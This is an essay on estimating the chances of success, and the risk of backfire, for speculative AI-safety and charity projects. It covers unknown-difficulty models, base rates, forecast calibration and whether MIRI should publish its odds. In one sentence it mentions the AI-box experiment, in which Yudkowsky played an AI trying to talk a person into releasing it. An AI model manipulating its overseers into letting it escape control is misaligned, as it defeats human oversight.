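Safety work can also cause harm when it succeeds. *AI Safety* (2024) starts from the premise that AI threatens human existence and argues that, under certain assumptions, safety measures are dangerous. For example, a method that prevents small accidents could make companies confident enough to deploy much more powerful systems, whose accidents would be far worse. The paper also explores ways to answer this argument. Still, a donor can't assume that the last part of the formula is positive just because a project is described as safety work.

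Some donors already see harm as a practical problem. The donor who backed a ban on superintelligence thought that a large minority of people in AI safety were predictably making things worse, and gave only to organisations that openly made preventing extinction their priority. That rule may exclude groups that have sold out, but it wouldn't detect the problem Dai described, since MIRI was quite open about its priorities.

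In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released a model that compares charitable projects across different causes and accounts for the possibility that a project does harm. The model runs 150,000 simulations with different assumptions, and in each one the project randomly works, does nothing or backfires.

The default settings for a very large project on AI risk gave it a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it did have an effect, there was a 70% chance that it would help and a 30% chance that it would do harm, with the harm 30% as large as the benefit. In 100,000 simulated futures, the project would help in about 1,890 and do harm in about 810, and the harm would cancel about 13% of the expected benefit. If the harm were as large as the benefit, it would cancel 43%. If it were more than about 2.3 times as large, the project's expected harm would exceed its expected benefit.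 These settings were placeholders that users could change, so they are not evidence about any real project.

A donor could get the same average by multiplying the benefit by a discount for failure, but would not see how much the results vary. When Rethink Priorities allowed for a very long future, its estimate of the average value of reducing such risks was positive in some runs of the model and negative in others, and became stable only after billions of simulations. Most of the value came from a few extreme cases, such as futures in which humanity spreads quickly through space.

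The model also assumes that its inputs vary independently. Rethink Priorities pointed out that if projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity would expand fastest, the expected value of reducing the risk might be massively negative. It had no particular reason to expect this correlation, but had not ruled it out.

Two donors who agree on all these numbers can still disagree about the grant. One may care only about the average outcome, while the other may especially dislike achieving nothing or doing harm, and so would give the 810 harmful futures extra weight. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* classes the second donor's attitude as a form of risk aversion.

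### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

The formula also requires an estimate of how much the money would raise a project's chance of success. For some work this is simple. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a huge pile of rubbish in a garden, where each extra dollar removes about the same amount. But nobody knows whether making advanced AI safe will take ten times as much work as people have done so far, or a thousand times.

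In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to estimate the effect of money on such problems. He assumed that a problem has a fixed difficulty, D, and that researchers solve it completely once their total spending reaches D, and not at all before then. They don't know D, even roughly, so he treated it as log-uniform between a lowest and a highest plausible cost, which means that every doubling of cost in that range is equally likely to contain D. For example, D is as likely to lie between $10 million and $20 million as between $1 billion and $2 billion.

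Call the highest plausible cost b, and suppose that researchers have spent z without success. They now know that D is more than z, so it must lie between z and b. On a logarithmic scale, the distance between those two is ln b − ln z, or ln(b/z), where ln is the natural logarithm. A small extra amount, dz, covers a distance of about dz/z on the same scale. The chance that the extra money reaches the solution is therefore the fraction of the remaining distance that it covers:

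chance = dz / (z × ln(b/z))

If solving the problem could cost up to 1,000 times what people have already spent, spending 1% more has a 0.01/ln(1,000) chance of solving it, or about 0.14%. Doublings give a quick check. Current spending would have to double about ten times to reach 1,000 times its level, so the next doubling has about a 10% chance of solving the problem. A 1% increase is about a seventieth of a doubling, which again gives about 0.14%.

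The highest plausible cost is mostly guesswork, but it makes surprisingly little difference:

| Highest plausible cost, compared with spending so far | Chance that 1% more spending solves the problem |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.43% |
| 100 times | 0.22% |
| 1,000 times | 0.14% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.07% |

Past spending matters much more. If the highest plausible cost is 1,000 times past spending in both cases, a $1 million grant has about a 1.4% chance of solving a problem on which people have spent $10 million, and about a 0.014% chance if they have spent $1 billion. This is a more exact version of Yudkowsky's argument from neglect.

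The effect of donating a million differs from the chance that the next million solves the problem, because without the donation, someone else's million might have found the same answer a little later. Cotton-Barratt explained in a follow-up that extra research usually helps by bringing a solution sooner. He estimated that research on nuclear fusion would return about $22 to society for every dollar. This assumed current spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1 trillion a year from success, and an even chance of success by the time researchers had spent 100 times as much as they had so far.

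When the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, a solution that comes sooner helps only if it comes in time. Suppose the field will have spent a total of Z by the time someone builds a dangerous AI, and that the donation doesn't change what others give. The donation makes the difference only if the problem costs more than Z but no more than Z + dz. Seen from today, the chance of that is dz / (Z × ln(b/z)). If the field's total spending grows tenfold by then, the 0.14 points fall to 0.014. A donor should therefore consider how much a field will spend in the future, as well as how much it has spent so far.

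This answer can go straight into the formula. Suppose the field has spent $100 million so far, a donor adds $1 million, and solving the problem in time would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The donation then reduces the risk by 0.014% × 10%, or about 14 in a million, before any allowance for harm.

The logarithm makes the result less sensitive to errors about difficulty, but not to errors in the other numbers. *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* presents a simple version of the model, and one person in the discussion under it used the model to estimate the value of research on ageing. Their earlier estimate, for a conference talk, was a couple of orders of magnitude more favourable, and they attributed the difference to having been in a more optimistic mood when they made it.

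The model is also wrong for problems that may be impossible to solve. For these, the donor should multiply the result by the chance that a solution exists, so a 50% chance would reduce 0.14 points to 0.07. That chance falls with each failed attempt. Suppose an engineer initially thinks there is a 25% chance that someone can design a bridge within a certain budget. If the engineer works through two-thirds of the plausible range of difficulty without finding a design, the chance falls to 10%.

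The formula gives even a few dollars some chance of solving a problem immediately, which is unrealistic when researchers can see that they are nowhere near a solution. Nobody expects another $100 to produce a working fusion power station today, for example. Cotton-Barratt thought this flaw mattered less than it seems to, because the extra money still brings a later solution closer. But the simple version of the formula requires some plausible chance of success within a decade or two, so it is unsuitable for something like travel to other stars.

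Researchers may also know something about a project's cost. If the project includes a long, predictable task, such as building a factory, it can't cost less than that task. If they already have a slow method that is certain to work, the project can't cost more than using that method. The chance of success then rises sharply around the known cost, instead of growing by the same amount with each doubling of spending.

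Past failures can be ambiguous too. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who has to keep thinking of new approaches to a problem without knowing how hard it is. When an approach fails, the problem may be very hard, or the approach may have been bad. A field that has spent $100 million on one bad idea has learned less about how hard its problem is than a field that has spent the same amount on twenty different ideas. Treating all past spending alike would make the first field's problem look harder than the evidence warrants.

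With AI safety, researchers might not know when they had succeeded. The model can rule out difficulties below z only on the assumption that they would have noticed a solution if they had found one. Researchers can measure whether a fusion reactor produces more energy than it uses, but a safety method might pass every test on today's AI systems and fail on a more capable one. The field could then stop too early, believing it had solved the problem, and extra money for research would not help unless some of it paid for better ways to check whether a method works.

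## Estimating the odds of a long shot, and how accurate such estimates are

All of these calculations require a probability of success. A forecaster can look up how often similar projects have succeeded, multiply the chances of success at each step in the plan, or average several people's estimates. Each method tends to produce a different kind of error, and a few funders have checked their forecasts closely enough to show how large the errors can be.

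### Starting from a base rate

A donor considering a small, speculative project could start with the record of the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives money to individuals and small groups trying to improve the long-term future. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, checked the outcomes of 23 of its grants at least two years after the fund made them.

| Result | Grants | Money |
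|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. The rate rises to 65% if the donor leaves out the six grants that Sempere could not judge, and falls to 41% if the donor counts dollars instead of grants. Sempere spoke of a success rate of 30% to 40%. A donor could therefore take a base rate anywhere from 30% to 65% from the same review.

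The six unclear grants matter a lot here. Sempere spent little time on each grant and relied mostly on quick web searches. At first he was inclined to treat a lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

Sempere's categories also measure success against expectations. He rated a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, as more successful than expected, because Miles's average audience per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. But he said it was still uncertain whether the videos had produced researchers, donors or any broader change. The review gives a base rate for visible progress, but nobody has one for preventing an AI catastrophe, because there is no set of past attempts to count.

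The choice of what to count matters just as much for new charities. Ambitious Impact, formerly Charity Entrepreneurship, researches promising ideas for charities and recruits people to found them, mostly in global health and animal welfare. Charity Entrepreneurship's *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* (2023) estimated that 40% of the organisation's charities matched or beat the most cost-effective ones in their fields. Another 40% were having some impact, and 20% had shut down or might do so.

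Several readers thought this was too good to be true. One asked whether the measurement was circular, since Charity Entrepreneurship chose ideas it already believed were excellent and then estimated that the resulting charities were excellent. The incubator agreed this was a real concern and said the best remedy was evaluation by outsiders such as GiveWell.

It also explained that its standard for success was lower than a start-up investor's. A charity that spent $1 million a year twice as effectively as GiveWell's top charities would count as a success, while an investor would hardly notice a company of that size. Perhaps one in 25 of its charities had a significant chance of growing as large as the most successful start-ups. So the same charities have a success rate of 40% by its own standard and less than 4% by an investor's.

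In Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026), the incubator's chief executive, Samantha Kagel, said that about 25% of its charities shut down within two years. She thought the figure could be higher, because a portfolio of risky projects ought to contain many failures. But she regarded the real failures as organisations that carry on too long with middling impact. A donor who counted every surviving charity as a success would miss these failures.

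### Adjusting for exceptional people

The next step is to adjust the base rate for whatever makes a project unusual. Yudkowsky and Shulman argued in the 2013 thread about how far anyone can do this.

Yudkowsky objected to how people use reference classes, the groups of past projects they compare a new one to. He thought people see that almost all the projects in the group failed, decide it would be arrogant to expect the new one to succeed, and stop examining the new project itself. He said this habit would have ruled out Apple and Google, as well as his own plan to write the most popular Harry Potter fan fiction on the internet and use it to recruit winners of mathematical olympiads. A method that gives low odds to every ambitious plan can't distinguish difficult plans from hopeless ones.

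Yudkowsky gave the example of Quixey, a start-up he had expected to fail because its idea wasn't good enough. Michael Vassar, who had previously run MIRI, predicted that it would succeed because its founder, Tomer Kagan, would succeed at anything he tried. Quixey got further than Yudkowsky had thought possible, so he began to trust Vassar's judgement of founders more. If some people can recognise such founders in advance, a donor who looks only at the base rate is ignoring useful evidence.

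Shulman replied that he had heard Vassar say similar things about a number of people and projects, and that most of them had not turned out like Quixey. A company can also get further than a sceptic expected without succeeding.

Yudkowsky made a stronger point when he said that sceptics must be willing to lose the argument. If someone's theory implies that an achievement is almost impossible and it happens anyway, they have to revise the theory a good deal rather than call the achievement unremarkable.

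Shulman accepted that evidence about individuals should count, but denied that base rates rule it out. A forecaster could combine statistics on start-ups with the founders' experience, the success rates of repeat founders, the opinions of leading investors and the private knowledge of former colleagues. He thought this method would have given Apple a medium chance of doing quite well, and between a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming enormous. Those odds were good enough to justify the attempt for young people who were keen on computers and willing to take risks.

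Such evidence can justify much higher odds for some people. One participant knew Mark Zuckerberg at college and, before Facebook, thought he was the most promising entrepreneur of anyone they knew, based on his intelligence, ambition and past achievements.

Shulman also pointed out that Yudkowsky had picked Apple and Google after they succeeded. A fair test would also include companies that failed even though their founders had looked just as good at the start. Shulman applied the same standard to Yudkowsky, whose record included the fan fiction but also several projects that had come to little. He thought this mix was about what one would expect from others who had shown similar talent when young.

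A forecaster can use a base rate and still distinguish between people. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 founders will be hugely successful, and that 5 of those 10 have an outstanding record, as do 50 of the other 990. A founder with an outstanding record then has a 5 in 55 chance of huge success, or about 9%, compared with 1% for founders in general.

If only 1 in 1,000 people succeed at something, however, an equally informative record raises the chance to only about 1%. Much of the disagreement about MIRI was of this kind. Another participant argued that an impressive success should raise the odds of solving problems of similar difficulty in related fields, but should raise them only a little for problems that are far harder or need other skills. Shulman would not have believed claims like MIRI's even from John von Neumann, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, unless von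 Neumann could persuade his peers. But Shulman said that two advances in AI by a small MIRI team, each as important as Judea Pearl's work on causal networks, would strongly support the view that MIRI could outperform the rest of the field.

It is easy to count the same evidence twice when adjusting an estimate. Suppose a famous investor backs the founder with the outstanding record, and such backing is also ten times as common among founders who will succeed as among those who won't. If the backing is new evidence, the founder's chance rises from 9% to about 50%. But if the investor relied only on that record, the chance should stay at 9%.

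The evidence on how far to adjust the base rate is mixed. Sempere found that grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better than the others, though there were few grants and he judged them himself. However, *you are a lottery ticket*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes research which found that founders' skills and experience had a limited effect on how start-ups performed, and that the few significant effects were as likely to be negative as positive. If that holds generally, Shulman's method would work but would seldom move an estimate far from the base rate.

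Founders tend to greatly overestimate their own chances. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, analysed data from 2,994 people who had recently become business owners. They found that 81% put their chance of success at 70% or better, though they had expected only cautious optimism, given how many businesses close. Bakels (2023), in *The Effect of Overconfidence and Underconfidence on Entrepreneurial Intent*, cites this result as a sign of overconfidence. For the group's estimates to be right overall, at least 57% of all the owners would have had to succeed, even if the other 19% had no chance at all.

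Bakels compares this with an estimate that only about 10% of new businesses succeed. The comparison is rough, because by success some owners may have meant only that the business would survive. But the owners also rated their own chances much higher than those of similar businesses, which is harder to explain by how they defined success.

Shulman noted that overconfidence is common among both entrepreneurs who succeed and those who fail. A donor therefore learns little from a founder's confidence, though the reasons for it may be informative. One participant in the thread thought donors also had reason to rely on base rates because most of them know too little about MIRI's research to judge it directly.

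### Multiplying the steps

When no past projects are similar enough, a forecaster can estimate the chance of completing each step of the plan and multiply those chances. Suppose a campaign must complete eight steps, from hiring a director to getting a law through parliament, and each has a 70% chance. The chance of completing all eight is 0.7⁸, or about 5.8%.

This figure leaves out second attempts. If one politician refuses to sponsor the law, the campaign can ask another. Suppose every step has a fallback that works half the time when the first attempt fails. The chance of completing a step is 70% plus half of the remaining 30%, or 85%, and the chance of completing all eight rises to 27%. The forecaster who listed only what had to go right would have underestimated the campaign's chances by a factor of almost five.

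The forecaster may also have treated the steps as unrelated. Suppose instead that there are no fallbacks, but half of all campaign teams are good, with a 90% chance of success at each step, and half are poor, with a 50% chance. The average chance at each step is still 70%. But a good team completes all eight steps 43% of the time and a poor team almost never does, so the plan's average chance of success is about 22%.

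| Assumption about the eight steps | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|
| 70% each, with no fallbacks | 5.8% |
| 70% each, with a 50% fallback for every step | 27% |
| 90% each for good teams, 50% each for poor ones, with no fallbacks | 22% |

This is why each estimate has to be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. A team that has completed seven steps is almost certainly a good one, so its chance of completing the eighth is about 89%.

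The estimate also depends on how many steps the forecaster divides the plan into. People who feel fairly confident about a step might give it a 90% chance, whether the step is large or small. If they do this for a plan with five steps, multiplying the chances gives 59%. If they divide the same plan into 20 steps, they get 12%. A sceptic can therefore make almost any project look unlikely to succeed by dividing it into more steps.

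An enthusiast can overestimate a plan's chance of success by forgetting some of the steps it needs. Three steps with an 80% chance each give 51%, but if the plan has three more such steps that nobody thought of, the real figure is 26%. The product is therefore worth comparing with a base rate, even a poor one. If multiplying the steps gives 0.1% for a type of project that has succeeded once in every 20 attempts, the forecaster has probably left out some routes to success.

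### Asking several judges

Averaging several people's estimates helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each person is typically wrong by 20 percentage points, and their errors are unrelated. The average of four estimates will typically be wrong by 10 points, and the average of 16 by 5.

Judges who have read the same articles or talked to one another will share some of their errors, and adding more judges won't remove these. If each judge's error combines a shared part of about 15 points with a personal part of the same size, one judge is typically wrong by 21 points, and the average of twenty-five judges is still wrong by about 15. Anyone collecting opinions about MIRI faced this problem. Anna Salamon, who knew both Yudkowsky and Shulman, warned in the 2013 thread that she, Shulman and Vassar had discussed one of the disputed points with each other and so were not independent sources.

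Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock showing that forecasts become more accurate when organisers select good forecasters, train them and combine their answers. A donor who asks only one expert can get an answer far from the average. GiveWell asked nine outside experts to predict US spending on global health in the 2026 financial year as a percentage of the 2024 level. Their answers ranged from 20% to 85%, with an average of 52%. A group of superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, also arrived at 52%, while GiveWell's staff averaged 36%.

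In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. On about 70% of them, the combined forecast beat one that treated every answer in the allowed range as equally likely. But it did worse than Metaculus usually did on questions of the same format, even though this tournament offered prize money.

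Questions that attracted more forecasters did not get more accurate answers. This may be because each question already had between 25 and 100 forecasters, so extra people had little to add. Forecasters tended to underestimate how quickly AI systems would improve on standard tests, and to overestimate growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

Forecasters also underestimated a later test result. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. One surprise can't show that either group is badly calibrated, but this one fits the pattern Prieto found. Underestimating AI progress could skew the estimated odds of many safety projects at once, since a ten-year research plan is less likely to finish in time if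 AI advances faster than expected.

AI systems can also judge the odds. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, tracks how accurately AI systems predict real events. A good score would not prove that they can forecast small research or policy projects, because there is much less public information about those. FutureSearch's AI forecasts for safety projects would be a more direct test, but most of them can't be scored until the end of 2028.

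### How accurate one funder's forecasts were

Open Philanthropy has the most detailed record of any funder in this area. When its staff recommend a grant, they can add predictions to the write-up, each with a probability and a deadline. For example, they gave a 70% chance that one grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by the start of 2018, and an 80% chance that they would want to renew another grant.

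According to *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022), the staff had made 2,850 such forecasts by March 2022. They had marked 743 of the 1,345 due forecasts as true or false.

He measured their accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

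A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Forecasters get the best (lowest) average score by stating the probability they believe. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecaster who says 80% will score 0.16 on average. Exaggerating to 100% raises the average to 0.20, and hedging at 50% raises it to 0.25.

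Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217, only somewhat better than always saying 50%. Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, divided the score into three parts:

0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

The 0.250 is what the staff would have scored by giving every event the same probability, equal to the proportion of events that came true (close to half). The 0.004 is the tiny penalty for poor calibration. The 0.037 is the reward for resolution, which means telling apart the events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The maximum possible reward was about 0.25.

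A resolution of 0.037 is like sorting all the events into two equal groups, "likely" and "unlikely", where about 69% of the likely events and 31% of the unlikely ones happen. This is far from perfect, but it would still help a donor choose between projects.

The staff spent only seconds or minutes on most forecasts. Muehlhauser, who wrote the organisation's internal guide to forecasting, suspected that this was why the forecasts had good calibration but low resolution. People can improve their calibration by learning how often they are wrong, but to improve their resolution they have to find out more about each project. The record therefore shows how accurate informed people's quick guesses are, but not how accurate their forecasts could be after a week's research.

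For comparison, untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, scored 0.21, and the Metaculus community averaged 0.15. Both groups answered different questions and could revise their forecasts, so their scores don't show that they were better forecasters.

The staff's most extreme forecasts were less reliable. They gave eight events a chance of more than 90%, and only slightly more than half happened. Eight is a small sample, but the miss is too large to dismiss. If each event had really had a 95% chance, three or more of the eight would have failed less than 1% of the time, unless the failures had a common cause.

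Events that the forecasters gave a 10% chance or less happened 12% of the time, although the forecasts for these events averaged 6%. There were at least 40 such forecasts. If there were 50, for instance, six events would have happened when three were expected, a difference that could easily be chance.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the Open Philanthropy report pointed out that small errors at both ends of the scale could add up to decent evidence of overconfidence. Prieto then fitted a line through the results and found some support for this. For each 10-point increase in the staff's confidence, the share of predicted events that happened rose by somewhere between 7.7 and just under 10 points.

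GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) found a similar pattern in 198 forecasts that had results, out of 660 that GiveWell made between 2021 and 2023. Unlikely events happened slightly more often than its researchers had predicted, and likely ones slightly less often. For example, forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, but 25% of those events happened.

Forecasters give a 6% chance to events they can imagine happening within a couple of years, such as a drug trial starting. We can't use the accuracy of these forecasts to judge whether an estimated 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe should be 2% or 0.01%, so we shouldn't conclude that long shots in general are twice as likely to succeed as people think.

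### What the record leaves out

Open Philanthropy's staff usually scored their own forecasts, so they could have unknowingly scored ambiguous results in their own favour. They also chose what to forecast, and Muehlhauser had warned that forecasters can look well calibrated by picking easy questions.

Staff who wanted a grant approved may also have felt pressure in the other direction, to sound confident, because their forecasts appeared in the documents arguing for it. This might explain some of the overconfidence above 90%.

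The 743 scored forecasts were not a random sample either. Staff often waited until a grant came up for renewal before scoring its forecasts, so projects that were still running were more likely to be missing. GiveWell had a related problem with a forecast it made in January 2022, which gave a 60% chance that a programme providing chlorine for drinking water would reach a certain level of cost-effectiveness in GiveWell's next estimate, due by April 2023. It didn't have enough new data by then to update the estimate, so it couldn't score the forecast. GiveWell concluded that it and the organisations it funds are often too optimistic about how long work will take. Leaving unfinished work out of the record will tend to hide this kind of error.

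Outside judges would remove some of these problems, but Prieto explained that it would be hard to use them. Many predictions involve confidential details or make sense only to someone who knows the project well, and outsiders could damage the funder's relationship with grantees by demanding information from them.

About half of the forecasts covered two years or less, and only 13% covered four years or more. The longer ones were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but Prieto thought this might be because staff avoided long-range questions that looked too hard. Muehlhauser had looked for a study without serious flaws that tested a large and varied set of forecasts ten or more years ahead, and hadn't found one.

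The forecasts therefore can't show whether Open Philanthropy is good at estimating the chance that a project prevents a catastrophe. Most of the published examples concern milestones and other events checkable within a few years, such as hires and renewals. Prieto also noted that an event's probability has nothing to do with its importance. The average score gives a forecast about a new employee the same weight as one about a pandemic.

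The Brier score is also a poor test of very small probabilities. Suppose projects of some type have a 1% chance of success. A forecaster who says 1% will average 0.00990, and one who says 0.1% will average about 0.00998. The second forecaster has underestimated the value of every grant by a factor of ten, yet the scores differ by less than 1%. Counting successes would distinguish the two forecasters better, but it requires many similar projects. Among 500, the first forecaster expects five successes and the second expects one at most, and no funder has 500 comparable attempts to prevent an AI catastrophe.

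Even when people can measure the final outcome, estimates can be far off. GiveWell reviewed one programme for children and found that it had been about twice as cost-effective as expected, saving around 8,000 lives. It had reached about twice as many children as expected, at about half the cost per child. In *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), GiveWell researcher Alex Cohen said the main lesson was that the estimates GiveWell makes before a grant are "pretty noisy". The reviews can contain mistakes too. GiveWell's *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* reports an error that GiveWell discovered 12 days after publishing the first version.

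Prieto's figures are now more than four years old. On the page for its Forecasting Fund, which it wound down in early 2026, Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still often make predictions about their grants, but it gives no newer accuracy figures.

### Why an estimate needs a date

An estimate needs a deadline, because a longer period gives an event more chances to happen. Suppose governments have a 2% chance each year of signing a treaty that limits advanced AI. The chance that they sign one is about 8% within four years and about 38% within 24 years. An organisation could truthfully quote either figure as the chance that its campaign will end in a treaty.

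Readers also need to know when the forecaster made the estimate. Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster gives a treaty a 5% chance of happening by the end of 2030. Later that year, the governments that would have to sign it open formal talks. The forecaster thinks such talks are four times as likely in futures that lead to a treaty as in futures that don't. Of every 100 futures that seemed possible in January, the 5 with a treaty now count four times as much as before relative to the 95 without one, so the chance rises to 20/(20 + 95), or about 17%. A donor who finds the old 5% undated on a website can't tell whether it already takes the talks into account.

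The estimate can also fall just because time passes. If the original 5% was spread evenly over the five years from 2026 to 2030, and three years pass with no treaty and no other news, only 2 of the 5 percentage points remain. The chance of a treaty in the last two years is then 2/97, or about 2%.

The odds for a group that campaigns for the treaty need a separate update. Once talks begin, diplomats may want the group's draft text, and a small donation might do more than before. Or the governments may be heading for an agreement they would reach without the group, in which case a treaty has become more likely but a donation less useful.

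## Whether an organisation should publish its odds

An organisation that has made a dated estimate of its chance of success must decide whether to show it to donors. A published figure helps donors compare options, but it may embarrass the organisation, discourage its staff or mislead people who see it out of context. MIRI's staff and supporters argued about this in the 2013 thread that Hurford started, and MIRI has mostly described its chances in words since then.

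### The objections in the 2013 thread

Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to estimate the chance of doing something that looks impossible. "We can work out what the probability of success was after we have succeeded," he wrote. In his AI-box experiment, he played an AI and tried to talk a person into releasing it. He asked what odds of success people would have given him if they hadn't known the result.

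But success wouldn't show what the probability had been, just as winning a lottery doesn't show that the odds were good. A donor also needs the estimate before giving. The unforeseen routes to success that Yudkowsky had warned about make an estimate less certain, but anyone who can apply a crude rule he later suggested for adjusting estimates can still produce a number. In 2022 he wrote that a plan for safe AI that seemed certain to work, even to him, might have a 50% chance in practice, while one that seemed to have a 40% chance would have none.

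His second objection was that the question "sets up a trap" by forcing him to appear arrogant. One participant sympathised, and thought it unfortunate that people can't politely give a high estimate of their own chances in public. But Rain, who gave MIRI a 10% chance, remarked that low odds are bad for recruitment and motivation. An organisation may therefore seem conceited if it says 50% and hopeless if it says 1%. "Medium" avoids both problems, because listeners can take it to mean whatever they find reasonable.

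Protecting motivation is a weaker reason for secrecy than it looks. Staff who made the estimate already know it, so publishing it can't discourage them further. Secrecy protects only the motivation of people who believe the odds are better than the estimate, such as new recruits. They are deciding what to do with their careers, so the estimate is as useful to them as it is to donors.

Yudkowsky also thought the discussion was wasted effort, and preferred to get on with the work and let other people debate the odds afterwards. Another participant replied that estimates are worth making for people choosing among several ways to reduce AI risk. Both can be right, because the organisation makes the estimate but donors get most of the benefit. If an estimate takes $2,000 of staff time and improves the use of $1 million in donations by 1%, it is worth $10,000, but the organisation may receive none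 of that money.

Yudkowsky was more patient when he could see what depended on the answer. After Shulman listed other places donors were considering giving to, Yudkowsky asked him and Hurford to always name concrete alternatives like these. He said this would make him far less likely to find the conversation annoying.

Avoiding the question can also make people suspicious. At Yudkowsky's request, Anna Salamon posted an email she had sent him about how his remarks came across. She and some others had wondered whether he was trying to protect a false belief. She stressed that he had never openly endorsed doing so and that they might have misread him. But she recalled him saying something like that it would be hard to do focused research while estimating a 1% chance of success, and he had avoided giving estimates in many contexts.

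Another reply in the thread pointed out that most people get annoyed when others criticise their plans, so listeners easily mistake annoyance at a pointless question for defensiveness. People may stop raising concerns if the annoyed person has power over them. An organisation that treats the question as a nuisance may therefore hear less criticism from its own staff, as well as telling donors less.

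### Disagreement, misquotation and secrecy

An organisation may have no single estimate to publish. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed people working on AI risk, and five of the respondents were MIRI researchers. They estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, and their answers imply chances of avoiding one of 34%, 30%, 30%, 4% and 2%. The average is 20%, which is not close to anyone's answer. Publishing only the average would have hidden the split between the three researchers at 30% or higher and the two below 5%.

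The simplest solution is to publish all the answers, as Bensinger did. MIRI similarly reported in its 2024 strategy update how soon its researchers expected AI to match human abilities in general. The median was 9 years and the mean 14.6, with one outlier at 52. The update also included a dissent from Lisa Thiergart, who thought MIRI had a greater advantage in research in the medium to long term and should keep a substantial focus on it while shifting towards policy. If MIRI can publish disagreements about timing and strategy, it could also publish disagreements about its chances of success.

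Another risk is that people will repeat a conditional estimate without its condition. A group might give itself a 20% chance of securing a treaty if governments open talks, and put the chance of talks at 10%. It can reduce this risk by stating the overall 2% chance first and then explaining the condition. People may still misquote the estimate, but estimates given in words are easy to misquote too.

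An organisation that publishes honest odds may also lose money to rivals that publish none. Suppose two groups each have a 2% chance of success. One publishes the figure, while the other only describes its promising approach, and donors guess that its chance is 10%. If donors give in proportion to the odds, the second group gets five times as much, unless donors have learned to treat a missing estimate as bad news. A funder could remove this advantage by asking every applicant to estimate the chance of the same event by the same date.

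Applicants could still exaggerate, because a group can claim a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe without much fear that anyone will prove it wrong. But donors can check its forecasts of nearer events, such as whether a government will use its work within two years, and see how often similar forecasts have come true. If an organisation's nearer forecasts have been accurate, its estimate of the final outcome deserves more trust.

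Publishing odds could give away something about research that an organisation wants to keep secret. MIRI, for example, decided years ago to keep its research private by default, for fear of helping people build dangerous AI sooner. A single overall probability would reveal very little about that research, but a change in it might reveal more. If MIRI raised its estimate from 2% to 10% in a month without explanation, competitors would suspect a breakthrough and might start looking for it. Publishing broad ranges on a fixed schedule would reduce this problem.

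Finally, an organisation that makes a clear claim can turn out to be wrong. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update worried that if MIRI concentrated on how hard it is to make AI safe and the field then appeared to make progress, people might stop believing MIRI about anything else, even if the progress was illusory. Another thought MIRI should say what it believed, and that people should trust it less on other topics too if it was wrong. Donors have good reason to prefer the second view, because they can't learn much from an organisation that never makes a claim specific enough to be wrong.

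### Whether low odds put donors off

Donors often give less when their donation is more likely to achieve little. This may be sensible, since a gift that is less likely to work has a lower expected impact. But some donors may also use that risk as an excuse to keep their money.

*Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (Exley, 2016) tested this in a laboratory experiment where participants evaluated risky payments to themselves and to a charity. They treated the two kinds of risk very similarly when they didn't have to trade their own money against the charity's. When they did, they became more averse to risk in the charity's payments and less averse to risk in their own.

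Suppose a participant values a 50% chance of $10 for the charity the same as a certain $5 for the charity, and values $5 for the charity the same as $4 in cash. A consistent participant would then value the gamble at $4 in cash. If the participant will give it up for only $2.50, the $1.50 difference can't come from a general dislike of risk or a low opinion of the charity, because both were already reflected in the earlier choices. Exley interpreted this kind of gap as people using risk as an excuse not to give.

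A later experiment by the economist Marie Claire Villeval and her co-authors suggests that an organisation with low odds wouldn't gain much by keeping quiet about them. Participants used uncertainty as an excuse not to give to a similar extent whether they knew the probabilities (risk) or didn't (ambiguity). Uncertainty about what a donation would cost gave them a stronger excuse than uncertainty about the good it would do.

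A reluctant donor may find "medium probability" about as good an excuse not to give as "10%". A vague answer might still raise more money if donors overestimate the odds, but the organisation would then be benefiting from their mistake.

Neither experiment tested whether a real organisation raises more money by publishing its odds. Donors who have looked for a project that is unlikely to succeed may also behave differently from people making small choices in a laboratory. In a column for VoxEU, Exley suggested that some people may seek or avoid information about charities' performance to find excuses. She left open how much of this information should be available.

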